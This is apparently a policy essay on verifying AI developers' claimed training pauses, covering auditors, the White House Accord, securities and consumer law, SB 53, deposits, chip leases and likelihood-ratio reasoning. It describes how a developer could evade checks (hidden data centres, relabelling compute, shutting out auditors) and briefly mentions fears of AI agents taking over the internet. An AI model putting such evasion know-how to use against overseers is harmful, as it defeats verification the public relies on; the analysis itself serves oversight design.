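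METR discloses most of this. It says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as Anthropic, have given it access and tokens. According to its list of updates, METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. If the $10 million was part of that total, it would be about a seventh of it.

METR has also publicly criticized Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. These reviews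 are good evidence that METR's ties to Anthropic don't stop it from disagreeing, but weaker evidence that it would accuse Anthropic of faking a pause, which would do far more harm to the company and to people METR's staff know.

How much Gyges's point about staffing matters depends on how small a training run the evaluators have to detect. METR had about 35 employees, and Anthropic had thousands. If examining one chip-hour takes two hours of work, the 86 draws that would probably expose a run of 10^25 FLOP at the example developer would take about four person-weeks. Six evaluators could finish them in less than a week. The 870 draws for a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 43 person-weeks, more than METR's entire assessment. The same six evaluators would need over seven weeks, which is longer than the pause. A team of METR's size could therefore check whether a developer had started a major pretraining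 run, but would struggle to certify that the developer had stopped all training.

The six would also need different methods. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the full and redacted drafts of Anthropic's report. METR staff later said that they had to assume many of the company's claims were made in good faith, and that their practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Such a review falls far below AAL-4 on Brundage's scale.

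The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Unlike a bank, which can't expel its government supervisors, Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges thought Anthropic could at least have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers. A developer planning a pause could sign one that runs from the start of the baseline until some weeks after the restart and gives the auditor the right to announce any loss of access the same day. The developer could still shut the auditor out, but the public would learn that something had changed.

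Two days after Gyges's post, Anthropic announced the contract with Accenture, which has far more staff than METR but is paid by Anthropic. To certify a pause, a developer could have METR monitor from inside the company and have a large accounting firm, chosen and paid through a third party, do the sampling and sign the statement.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page accord calls for four layers of oversight. Companies should have internal controls on their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside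 auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive all the reports.

If the signatories keep to the accord, each will soon have an outside auditor who knows its training systems. That would remove one of the main obstacles to certifying a pause at short notice, since a developer that stops training after an accident has no time to find an auditor and negotiate access. But under the accord the auditor judges only whether safety controls work, and a company can have excellent controls while it continues training. The developer would have to add certification of the pause to the auditor's contract.

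The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Mascellino, the accord sets out what the outside auditor should assess but not who should choose or pay the auditor. Each company can presumably hire its own, as the factories in Gujarat did.

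Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could collect fees from all six companies and assign auditors at random, though nothing announced with the accord suggests that it will. These are the two features of the Gujarat reform that no developer can fully provide alone.

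## Making a false disclosure expensive

The White House Accord has no penalty for a signatory that fakes a pause. But a developer can repeat its claim where a lie would cost money, such as in a filing to investors, a safety policy that state law covers, or a contract backed by a deposit. This would cost an honest developer little, because it would pay the penalty only if it made a mistake.

### How large the penalty has to be

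The expected penalty for a lie is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss that follows, p × L. Suppose being believed while it is still training is worth $500 million to a large developer, and there is a 10% chance that somebody exposes it. The lie pays unless

L > $500 million / 0.10 = $5 billion.

At the same odds, a $1 million fine gives an expected penalty of $100,000, a five-thousandth of what the developer gains.

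If the loss comes from a court, p is smaller than the chance that somebody discovers the training, because someone with the right to sue also has to bring a case and win it. If that happens half the time, p falls to 5% and the loss must exceed $10 billion. Lawsuits are also slow. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $5 billion judgment four years away costs the developer about $3.4 billion in today's money.

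### False statements to investors

Anthropic announced its delay after its shares had been trading on Nasdaq for eleven days. The offer price of $83 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The shares opened 34% above that price, Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported.

US securities law therefore applied to what Anthropic told investors. The main rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule applies to a chief executive's blog posts as well as formal filings, and it also covers shares in private companies.

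The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue under the rule for fines and repayment of gains. It must prove that the statement was material, that it was false or misleading, and that the speaker knew this or was reckless. Federal prosecutors can charge people who lied willfully, and those convicted face up to 20 years in prison. Investors can sue for damages if they traded after the statement, but they must also prove that they relied on it and that it caused their loss. Courts usually presume reliance when shares trade in a large, open market. To show that the statement caused their loss, investors typically point to a fall in the share price when the truth came out.

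Anthropic offered 980 million shares. Early investors and staff usually have to wait months before they can sell, so if somebody had exposed a lie soon after the announcement, buyers with a claim could hardly have held more shares than that. To owe them $5 billion, Anthropic would have had to inflate the price by about $5.10 a share, or 6% of the offer price. The shares rose by more than that on the day of the announcement, but investors would have to show how much of the rise came from the delay rather than from the rest of Amodei's essay. Insurers also often pay part of a settlement.

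A fall in the company's share price could be a larger loss than a court penalty, and it could come sooner. A fall of a third of 1% would reduce the value of a $1.5 trillion company by $5 billion. But the executives who decided to lie would share that loss with all the other shareholders, so the threat of prison might deter them more.

Part of Anthropic's claim is specific enough to be proved false. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed "the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". If the run had begun in November, this would be a false statement about a past event. The January start, however, is a forecast, and the law protects a listed company's forecasts if the company gives meaningful warnings or did not know they were false.

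Only someone who knows the original start date can check a delay of "at least six weeks". If the run was due on 20 November, Anthropic could start it on 1 January, but if it was due on 30 November, Anthropic would have to wait until 11 January.

"Our next model" leaves more room for evasion because, as Rojas noted, Anthropic did not name the model. It could in principle pretrain a different large model and say the promise did not cover it. Rojas also quoted a footnote in which Amodei said that continuing smaller-scale research would "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Without a limit in FLOP, nobody can say when research stops being smaller-scale. Misleading statements break the rule even if they are literally true, but investors would have to prove what a reasonable reader had understood.

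A developer willing to take on more legal risk could put the claim in its next quarterly report to the SEC, which the chief executive and finance chief must personally certify. The report could give the planned start date, the first and last day of the pause, and the largest job the developer will run in the meantime. A prospectus would be stronger still, because a company is liable to buyers for a material falsehood in it even if the mistake was honest, but Anthropic announced its delay too late to include it in one.

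### False statements to customers

Consumer-protection law generally does not require proof that a company meant to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. Only the FTC can sue under its own statute, and for a first deception it usually gets an order to stop, so the expected fine for one fake pause is close to zero. A company that breaks the order faces fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

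California's Unfair Competition Law allows fines for a first violation. The state attorney general and some local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation if the public was likely to be deceived. Customers can sue too, but only if they lost money because of the deception, and they can recover only what they paid. A $5 billion fine would require two million violations. Courts have sometimes counted each misleading message as a separate violation, so a company with millions of Californian users could in theory reach that number, but a judge would probably set a much smaller fine.

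A developer might argue that consumer law does not apply to claims about a pause, because a pause is not a product. Nike made a similar argument after a Californian activist sued it over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' Asian factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that the statements were commercial speech, even though Nike had made them in press releases and letters, and let the case proceed. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. In 2004 California's voters limited private suits of this kind to people who had lost money.

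California is now applying the same law to AI safety promises. It sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state has yet to prove this. If a court accepts that such assurances can deceive consumers, prosecutors could make a similar case against a developer that faked a pause.

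Prosecutors can also demand records that the public never sees, though they may not get them quickly. The attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). When the state sued almost seven weeks later, by which time a six-week pause would have ended, it complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

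Vague wording protects a developer less under consumer law, because courts ask what impression it leaves on an ordinary reader. OpenAI's September pause included a halt to running its most capable models with tools. If OpenAI had kept running its second-best model with tools, a prosecutor would have had to show that ordinary readers thought the halt covered that model too. The halt to all training was much clearer, and any training job would have contradicted it.

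### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, prohibits frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about how they follow their frontier AI framework, the safety policy that the law requires them to publish. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Only large developers face a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

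Six false weekly updates might count as six violations, for a maximum penalty of $6 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $600,000. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million per violation. Even the original maximum would have been far too low to deter a lie worth $500 million.

The attorney general would also have to show that a pause claim was about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. Anthropic said it wanted to improve security and alignment, which probably counts as managing such a risk. But the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later RL, so Anthropic could argue that a model whose pretraining had not begun did not yet qualify.

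OpenAI's August pause fits SB 53 better because OpenAI connected the pause to its Preparedness Framework. If that is the framework SB 53 requires, a false claim to have paused under it could break the law's rule on statements about the framework, regardless of the model's size.

A developer could strengthen its claim by writing the pause into its framework, for example as "no pretraining job above 10^24 FLOP before 11 January". Starting a larger job would then itself be a violation, because SB 53 also penalizes a large developer for not following its own framework. The developer could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

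SB 53 may do more to raise the chance of detecting a false disclosure than to raise the developer's loss if caught. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections cover only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out many of the engineers who would notice a secret pretraining run. A broader California law protects other employees who report lawbreaking. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing it.

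All these laws mainly punish false or misleading statements, so they make it safer for a developer to say little or be vague. A company that says nothing about its training can hardly break them.

### Contracts and deposits

If a rival stopped training because it believed a fake pause, it could sue the developer for fraud. It would have to prove that the developer knew the claim was false and meant others to act on it, and that the rival's reliance on it was reasonable. Courts might not consider it reasonable to stop training because of a blog post. Tort law, which makes companies pay for harm they cause carelessly, would help only if somebody was harmed, for example by a model trained in secret. In a passage that Mowshowitz quoted, Amodei wrote that AI regulation should not weaken this liability.

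A contract can remove much of this uncertainty because the developer can specify exactly what would trigger a payment. It could promise its business customers a refund of six weeks' fees if an auditor finds that it ran a training job above 10^24 FLOP between two specified dates. To collect, the customers would need only the auditor's finding, not proof that the developer meant to deceive them or that the pause had influenced their decision to buy.

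The developer could also put down a deposit that it loses if the pause is fake. The agreement should settle:

- which jobs, sites and dates it covers;
- who decides whether the developer has broken it;
- what happens if the auditor cannot finish the work;
- who receives the money.

If the developer shuts the auditor out, it should lose the deposit, since otherwise a dishonest developer would do that to keep its money. The auditor must not receive any of the deposit. The money also shouldn't go to a charity that the company's founders would have supported anyway, because losing it would then hurt them much less.

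American courts often refuse to enforce a penalty out of proportion to the harm a breach causes, so a recipient that had lost nothing might never collect. The developer could reduce this risk with a standby letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay whoever presents a specified document, in this case the auditor's signed finding. Except in cases of fraud, the bank would have to pay even if the developer disputed what had happened.

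An honest developer that makes a deposit ties up its money and runs a small risk of losing it through an auditor's mistake. The table is based on the assumptions that tying up money costs 4% a year, that the deposit lasts six months, and that the auditor wrongly accuses 1 in 100 honest developers. Each deposit in the table is the smallest that cancels out a gain of $500 million.

| Chance of catching a fake pause | Deposit needed | Expected cost to an honest developer |
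|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | $150 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $30 million |
| 95% | $526 million | $16 million |

A company of Anthropic's size could afford even the largest of these deposits. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the shares in its offering. At $83 each, those shares raised about $79 billion, and a $5 billion deposit would have tied up about 6% of that. But better auditing makes the same promise far cheaper. No deposit of this kind by OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known.

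### Giving up chips

Developers can also support a claimed pause with visible acts that would be wasteful if they were still training. These acts have to interfere with training itself. Rojas reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, but the company could still train its next model in the meantime.

Renting out the training chips is more relevant. Suppose the example developer leases its 80,000 training accelerators to an unrelated company for six weeks at $2 an hour each. It receives about $160 million whether or not it has paused. If it is still training, it must replace the chips, and it loses the difference between the replacement price and the $2 it receives. Replacements would have to cost more than $8.20 an hour to wipe out a gain of $500 million. They would not cost that much in an ordinary market, but 80,000 accelerators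 linked closely enough for one job may be impossible to find at short notice, particularly in secret.

If a developer leases out its chips during a pause, the tenant can confirm the lease, and an auditor can check that the tenant is not training models for the developer. The lease is hard to reverse if the developer has no right to take the chips back early. If the developer can recall them at a day's notice, the lease is almost no evidence of a pause. Outsiders should also check whether the developer was already renting out spare chips before the pause, because the lease may then be ordinary business.

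A developer that rents its chips could instead give up its reservation with the cloud company. The cloud company can confirm this, and once it has promised the chips to another customer, the developer may have to wait months to get them back. Anthropic could have done this with any capacity it had reserved for the November run. That would have been good evidence of a postponement, because a company about to start a large run would be very reluctant to give up the chips it needs.

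Postponing deliveries of new chips is weaker evidence. If the example developer delayed all 35,000 accelerators due during its pause by six weeks, it would lose the use of 35 million chip-hours, worth about $71 million, but it could still train on the 200,000 it started with. The supplier could confirm the change, and the developer might find it hard to reverse if another customer took its place in the queue. However, developers also postpone deliveries because a building or a power connection is late, so an outsider would need to see that the site was ready for the chips.

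### Moving staff

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that the announcement was more than a delay because it involved several costly steps, including Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

Losing staff does cost a developer that is still training more than one that has stopped, because pretraining engineers have less to do when there is no pretraining. The difference may be small, though. Suppose a developer has 1,000 people building models and moves 100 of them. In the formula that Tadepalli used, progress is proportional to labor^0.55, so with the same compute it would fall to

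0.9^0.55 ≈ 0.944

of its former rate. Over six weeks, a developer that kept training would lose about two and a half days of progress. Moving senior leaders could cost more than the formula suggests, since others may depend on their decisions.

Embedded evaluators could check whether the people transferred still work on training code, but the public has only Anthropic's total for the number transferred. A manager could also reverse a transfer in a day. According to Nolan, the dozens of staff Anthropic moved earlier would do safety and security work "indefinitely", but that doesn't set a minimum period.

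Anthropic might also have moved the staff even if it had not delayed the run. It needed people to secure its models after the incidents it disclosed in July, and it was under public pressure. Nolan reported that a coalition declared Anthropic was not a safe AI lab days before the company's market debut, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the debut.

A developer that transfers staff away from model training could make the transfers better evidence of a pause by giving an auditor the names, setting the earliest date anyone may return, and revoking those people's permission to start jobs on the training clusters. It could restore the permissions in minutes, but the access logs would record the change.

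## Assembling the disclosures and judging them together

A rival deciding whether to match a six-week pause needs evidence within the first week or two, so the developer has to do most of the preparation before the pause begins.

### A timetable for the developer

Suppose the example developer plans to run no training job above 10^24 FLOP from 19 October to 29 November 2026. It could work to this timetable:

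| Date | What the developer records or releases |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Starts weekly compute figures and a ledger of chips and sites, and stops deleting job and maintenance logs |
| July 2026 | Signs the auditor's contract and lets outsiders install and seal their instruments |
| Early October | Deposits the baseline with the auditor, publishes its cryptographic fingerprint, and authorizes the utility to release readings |
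| 19 October | Publishes the exact claim, the first and last hour, the number of accelerators covered, and the dates of all later releases |
| 2 and 16 November | Publishes the compute account for the past two weeks, with a short letter from the auditor |
| 30 November | Announces the restart before the first training job begins |
| By 31 December | Releases the final account, utility readings that run past the restart, the auditor's full statement and a list of corrections |
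| May 2027 | Publishes the exact figures behind any bands or index |

The developer should announce any change in the scope of the pause, or any loss of the auditor's access, on the day it happens instead of waiting for the next report.

The compute account and the telemetry need the most lead time, because network traffic can't be recorded after the fact. But a utility normally keeps at least a year of past readings, so the developer can sign the authorization to release them a few days before the pause and still get a baseline.

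The restart gives observers a second chance to test the claim. If the developer leaves its training chips idle, its power use should fall by 90 megawatts on 19 October and rise by about as much after 30 November. A broken transformer could also explain the fall, but the repair would be unlikely to finish on a date the developer had named six weeks earlier. If the chips go to customers instead, the traffic between machines should change on the same two dates.

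A developer that stops after an accident, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, has to start at the 19 October row with whatever records it happens to keep.

### Three packages

The developer can choose among three packages, each disclosing more than the one before. The basic package is a dated statement with an account of the developer's compute. The audited package adds utility records and a limited audit, and the instrumented package adds telemetry from instruments that outsiders own. Nobody has yet assembled any of these packages for a pause, so the preparation times below are rough estimates.

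| Package | Preparation time | Secrets exposed | What a liar would have to forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 to 4 weeks if job logs exist, 3 months or more if not | To the public: roughly how compute divides among training, research and customers | Its own job labels and totals |
| Audited | 2 to 4 months | To the auditor: sites, invoices and a sample of jobs | Invoices and the original records of sampled jobs, as well as meter readings unless it trains at an unlisted site |
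| Instrumented | 6 to 18 months | To inspectors: signs of model size and training method | All of that, plus the physical behavior of its chips |

The instrumented package takes longest because the equipment is still experimental. Monfared and colleagues note that even high-end chips such as Nvidia's H100 have no sealed log, so the developer can't rely on its chips' own records instead.

Interviews with staff need far less preparation and belong in the audited package. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated human sources, such as whistleblowers and interviews, as feasible in under a year, which put them among the methods closest to ready in its survey. Human sources work best when a lie needs many accomplices, as hiding a large training run would.

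The packages also differ in whether they reveal what a developer owns or what it does. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, pointed out that a list of data centers is much less useful to a competitor than records of how a company trains its models. They noted that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A developer can therefore give an auditor its full list of sites with fairly little competitive risk, and that list matters more than anything else in the three packages.

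### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

An outsider can combine several disclosures by multiplying their likelihood ratios:

odds after = odds before × Λ₁ × Λ₂ × … × Λₙ,

where each Λ is the ratio for one disclosure. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on solving hard problems reliably with imperfect checks, proves the rule for a single check. The proof assumes that the check's errors are independent of the errors in whatever it is checking.

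Suppose an outsider starts at even odds and gives the example developer's disclosures these invented ratios:

- statement: 1.1
- compute account: 1.5
- utility records: 2
- limited audit: 2
- telemetry: 5

The account gets slightly more than an unchecked one would because a few suppliers have confirmed its totals. The utility records get only 2 because the developer may have given its chips to customers. Telemetry gets 5 on the assumption that outsiders' instruments cover some rooms and the developer's own signed feeds cover the rest. Multiplied together,

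1.1 × 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 33,

so the odds become 33 to 1 and the outsider's confidence rises from 50% to 97%.

This is too optimistic, because all the disclosures except the statement start from the developer's list of sites. Suppose a cheating developer has a 10% chance of keeping a whole site out of every record. When it succeeds, everything the outsider sees looks just as it would in a real pause. The other 90% of the time, the five disclosures work as before. The combined ratio is then

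1 / (0.10 + 0.90/33) ≈ 8,

and the outsider's confidence is about 89%.

The possibility of a hidden site hurts the best package most:

| Package | Ratio if no site is hidden | Confidence | Ratio with a 10% chance of a hidden site | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.65 | 62% | 1.5 | 61% |
| Audited | 6.6 | 87% | 4.2 | 81% |
| Instrumented | 33 | 97% | 7.9 | 89% |

If there is a 10% chance of a hidden site, the combined ratio cannot exceed 10, however good the evidence about the listed sites. Even with perfect instruments in every listed room, the outsider would be 91% confident that the pause is real.

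### Why more documents may not help

Engineers who design backup systems measure this problem with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, borrows this measure. In the example, if every honest developer passes, telemetry alone misses 28% of cheats. Hidden sites account for 10 of those 28 percentage points, so telemetry's beta factor is about 36%. Among cheats that get past all five disclosures, hidden sites account for 79%.

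People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students working separately write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran a million tests. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. An accountant, an engineer and a statistician who all start from the same list of sites could likewise all be misled by an error in that list.

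Long reports have the same weakness. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) argued that length does not measure completeness. Anthropic's risk reports and model documentation run to hundreds of pages, but Ball pointed to Amodei's concession in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Baker and colleagues reason that a cheating developer has to defeat only one part of a checking system and will choose the part where it is least likely to get caught, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. They divide the work into checking that a developer's declared uses are accurate and permitted, that its known clusters have no undeclared uses, and that it has no undeclared clusters. Meters and probes at listed sites don't help with checking for undeclared clusters.

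For the example developer, a sixth document about the listed sites, with a ratio of 5, would raise the outsider's confidence only from 89% to 90%. A search that cut the chance of a hidden site from 10% to 2% would raise the outsider's confidence to 95%. To find a hidden site, the search must start from something other than the developer's list, such as suppliers' delivery and rental records, the developer's payments, satellite images or private reports from staff.

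Tracing chips from the factory would probably still leave enough of them unaccounted for to carry out a secret training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers can link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. It projects that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would need only about 6,900 of the example developer's accelerators for six weeks.

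Large training runs are also much harder to hide than small ones. Those 6,900 accelerators would draw about 10 megawatts, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 69,000 accelerators and 103 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* likewise concluded that a secret site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, although nobody could fully rule one out. An outsider might therefore allow a 10% chance of a hidden site when a developer claims to have stopped all training, and perhaps 2% when it claims only to have postponed a very large run.

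Outsiders can test how much their conclusion depends on any one source by removing it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which is about detecting AI-made images and video, recommends stress tests of this kind because two detectors trained on the same data don't provide independent evidence. If the electricity file came through the example developer, an outsider might discard it. The combined ratio would then fall from 33 to 16.5 and confidence from 97% to 94%, ignoring the possibility of hidden sites. If the auditor had only reread the developer's telemetry, the audit would add almost nothing and should be removed too. If the list of sites proved false, only the statement would be left, and its ratio is 1.1.

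### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

A missing baseline is the most common problem and among the least suspicious, because a developer forced to stop by an accident may never have kept weekly figures. Outsiders can ask for records that exist anyway, such as a year of cloud invoices and the utility's past meter readings. They should worry more if the developer refuses to release these records.

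A change in categories as the pause begins is more serious. If the developer used to count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as training, and now counts them as internal inference, it can report a fall in training without stopping anything. Westover and Sheffield (2026) argued in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that definitions have to hold up even when companies reframe their work to avoid them. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. The developer may have an honest reason for the change, such as a new kind of job or an error its accountants found. It can show this by recalculating the baseline under the new categories.

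A developer that releases data late has time to alter its records, and averaged data can hide when a pause began. If the example developer kept training for the first two weeks of its six, its average training share would still fall from 40% to 13%, which looks like a large cut. But data may be late because a supplier was slow, and a developer may average its figures to keep rivals from learning when its training runs start. The delay or averaging is less suspicious if the developer announced it on the first day and gave the auditor the weekly figures on time.

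Sometimes the detailed claim is narrower than the announcement. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios, but the company's August post described only partial stops. Outsiders should test the narrower claim and give the developer credit only for that. The difference isn't evidence of bad faith, because executives often simplify in interviews and journalists shorten what they say.

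A refusal to answer a follow-up question is the hardest sign to interpret. The developer may have promised its customers confidentiality, or its lawyers may worry about antitrust law or a pending case. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a state refusing to cooperate has something to hide, but a developer that discloses voluntarily hasn't agreed to that rule. Suppose 20% of honest developers and 60% of dishonest ones would refuse a particular question. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of one third and lower an outsider's confidence from 89% to 72%. Showing the auditor the answer in private should restore most of the lost confidence.

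Warning signs can also share a cause. A badly run finance department could produce a missing baseline, late reports and a change of categories, so an outsider who multiplied the three ratios as if the signs were independent would judge the developer too harshly.

The developer and the auditor should agree before the pause on what happens when something looks wrong. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that a cheat will not fear detection if it can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and that an agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every software bug as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, and finally temporary shutdowns of the clusters in question. For a voluntary pause, the auditor might have three days to get an explanation and another week to examine the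 machines before publishing the problem as unresolved.

### A six-week delay like Anthropic's

The basic package could be ready by 11 January 2027, six weeks after Anthropic's announcement on 30 November. Anthropic already breaks down its compute spending for investors, and in September it published figures on how its research used compute over one week.

The full audited package probably could not be assembled in time, because the companies that rent computing capacity to Anthropic would first have to agree to release electricity readings. But those readings would show little about a training run that never began, and METR's embedded evaluators could start the audit without them. The instrumented package would take far too long to assemble.

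The best realistic offer is therefore the basic package with a narrow audit, in which the evaluators look for any job large enough to be the postponed run. They would probably notice a run that large, so suppose this audit has a ratio of 8. Multiplying by 1.1 for the statement and 1.5 for the account gives 13.2. A 2% chance of a hidden site reduces this to about 10.6. An outsider who was 50% confident that no such run had begun would then be 91% confident.

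This would not prove that Anthropic had delayed anything. For there to be a delay, the run must not have started, and it must have been going to start in November otherwise. If an outsider is 91% confident of the first and 70% confident of the second, and treats them as independent, the chance that both are true is 64%. Anthropic could raise the outsider's 70% confidence by showing evaluators its plans from before the decision.

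The package would also not show how much the delay slowed Anthropic's research. Lifland warned that when a company delays training runs but keeps improving its methods, it builds up a "software overhang", a stock of improvements it can use all at once when training resumes. Rivals could also steal those improvements in the meantime. To detect an overhang, outsiders would need to know how much compute went to experiments in December, even though Anthropic never promised to limit experiments as part of the delay.

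### The case against full disclosure for a short pause

The debate in 2026 was mostly about "pacing", or slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Even people who favor pacing can reasonably doubt that a company pausing alone should open its records.

The evidence is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a rival has agreed to stop if the example developer stops. Compared with both of them racing, the rival gains $50 million if both really stop and loses $100 million if it stops while the developer secretly trains. It should keep to the deal if its confidence q satisfies

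50q > 100(1 − q),

which means q must be above 67%. With a 10% chance of a hidden site, the basic package gives 61%, which is too low. The audited package gives 81%, which is enough, and the instrumented package would not change the rival's decision. If the rival stood to lose $250 million, it would need more than 83%, and only the instrumented package would do.

No rival had publicly promised to match Anthropic's delay, so competitors may have had no decision that the evidence could change. Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The safety benefit was also small. Lifland's group estimated that the delay held back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Disclosed trade secrets, however, remain exposed long after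 a six-week pause ends.

Full disclosure also burdens the wrong company, because the developer that pauses reveals how it uses its chips while the rival that keeps training reveals nothing. IFP wants near-term policies to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies, but a norm that only pausing developers must disclose would disadvantage them. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. Giving away training methods during the halt would further weaken that position.

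Outside checks may also accomplish little without the threat of punishment. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. A developer can impose some penalties on itself through contracts and deposits, but that adds to the cost of a pause that nobody has offered to match.

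These arguments are strong against the instrumented package but weak against the basic one. They also mainly concern rivals, while staff, investors and governments may act on the evidence even if no competitor does. Most of what these groups need fits into a dated statement, an index of computing use and an auditor's conclusion.

### The case for practicing now

The main argument for disclosure during a short pause is that a joint pause may come with little warning. In September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. If instruments take 6 to 18 months to prepare, a developer that starts only after an agreement could have them ready too late. It also could not produce a year's baseline on demand.

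Dean and Larsen argue that if companies have already built and tested a system of verified accounts, governments can use it to write more workable rules faster. They also expect that having to publish would make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully, to make sure they were not lying. Those checks could expose a team that had kept a run going without telling its managers.

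The same accounts could support much stronger measures than a six-week delay. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would postpone an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year. Nobody could enforce such a limit without knowing how companies use their compute.

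Practice would also show how often the checks fail. During a real pause, every alarm is false, so the developer and the auditor could learn what usually causes false alarms. To test whether the checks miss cheating, they could have a few engineers start a small, authorized training job without telling the auditor when or where. The developer would have to announce in advance that it planned such a test and allow for it in the terms of the pause. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and adversarial tests because inspectors' devices will probably be easy to get around until researchers have improved them.

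Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Leicht was skeptical of pauses but thought that if nobody worked out enforcement methods in advance, policymakers would end up using flawed ones. Lifland also saw value in practicing, but was referring to Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research, not to the pretraining delay.

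A government may not need all this practice to order a simple stop. The AI Futures Project thought the United States could already make its companies slow down with almost no preparation, for example by requiring them to use all their compute for outside customers. The group wrote that preparation would make a slowdown cheaper and more effective. Even a complete stop of this kind would leave gaps, because companies could generate training data beforehand and keep making their models cheaper to run.

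How much a developer should disclose during a short pause therefore depends on what it can reuse. It can reuse the chip ledger, job logs, baseline and auditor's contract in the next pause, and these reveal little to rivals if the auditor keeps the details private. Outside instruments reveal more and are still unproven, so a developer pausing alone could limit them to one room of one cluster and offer to extend them to every site once a competitor agreed to do the same.
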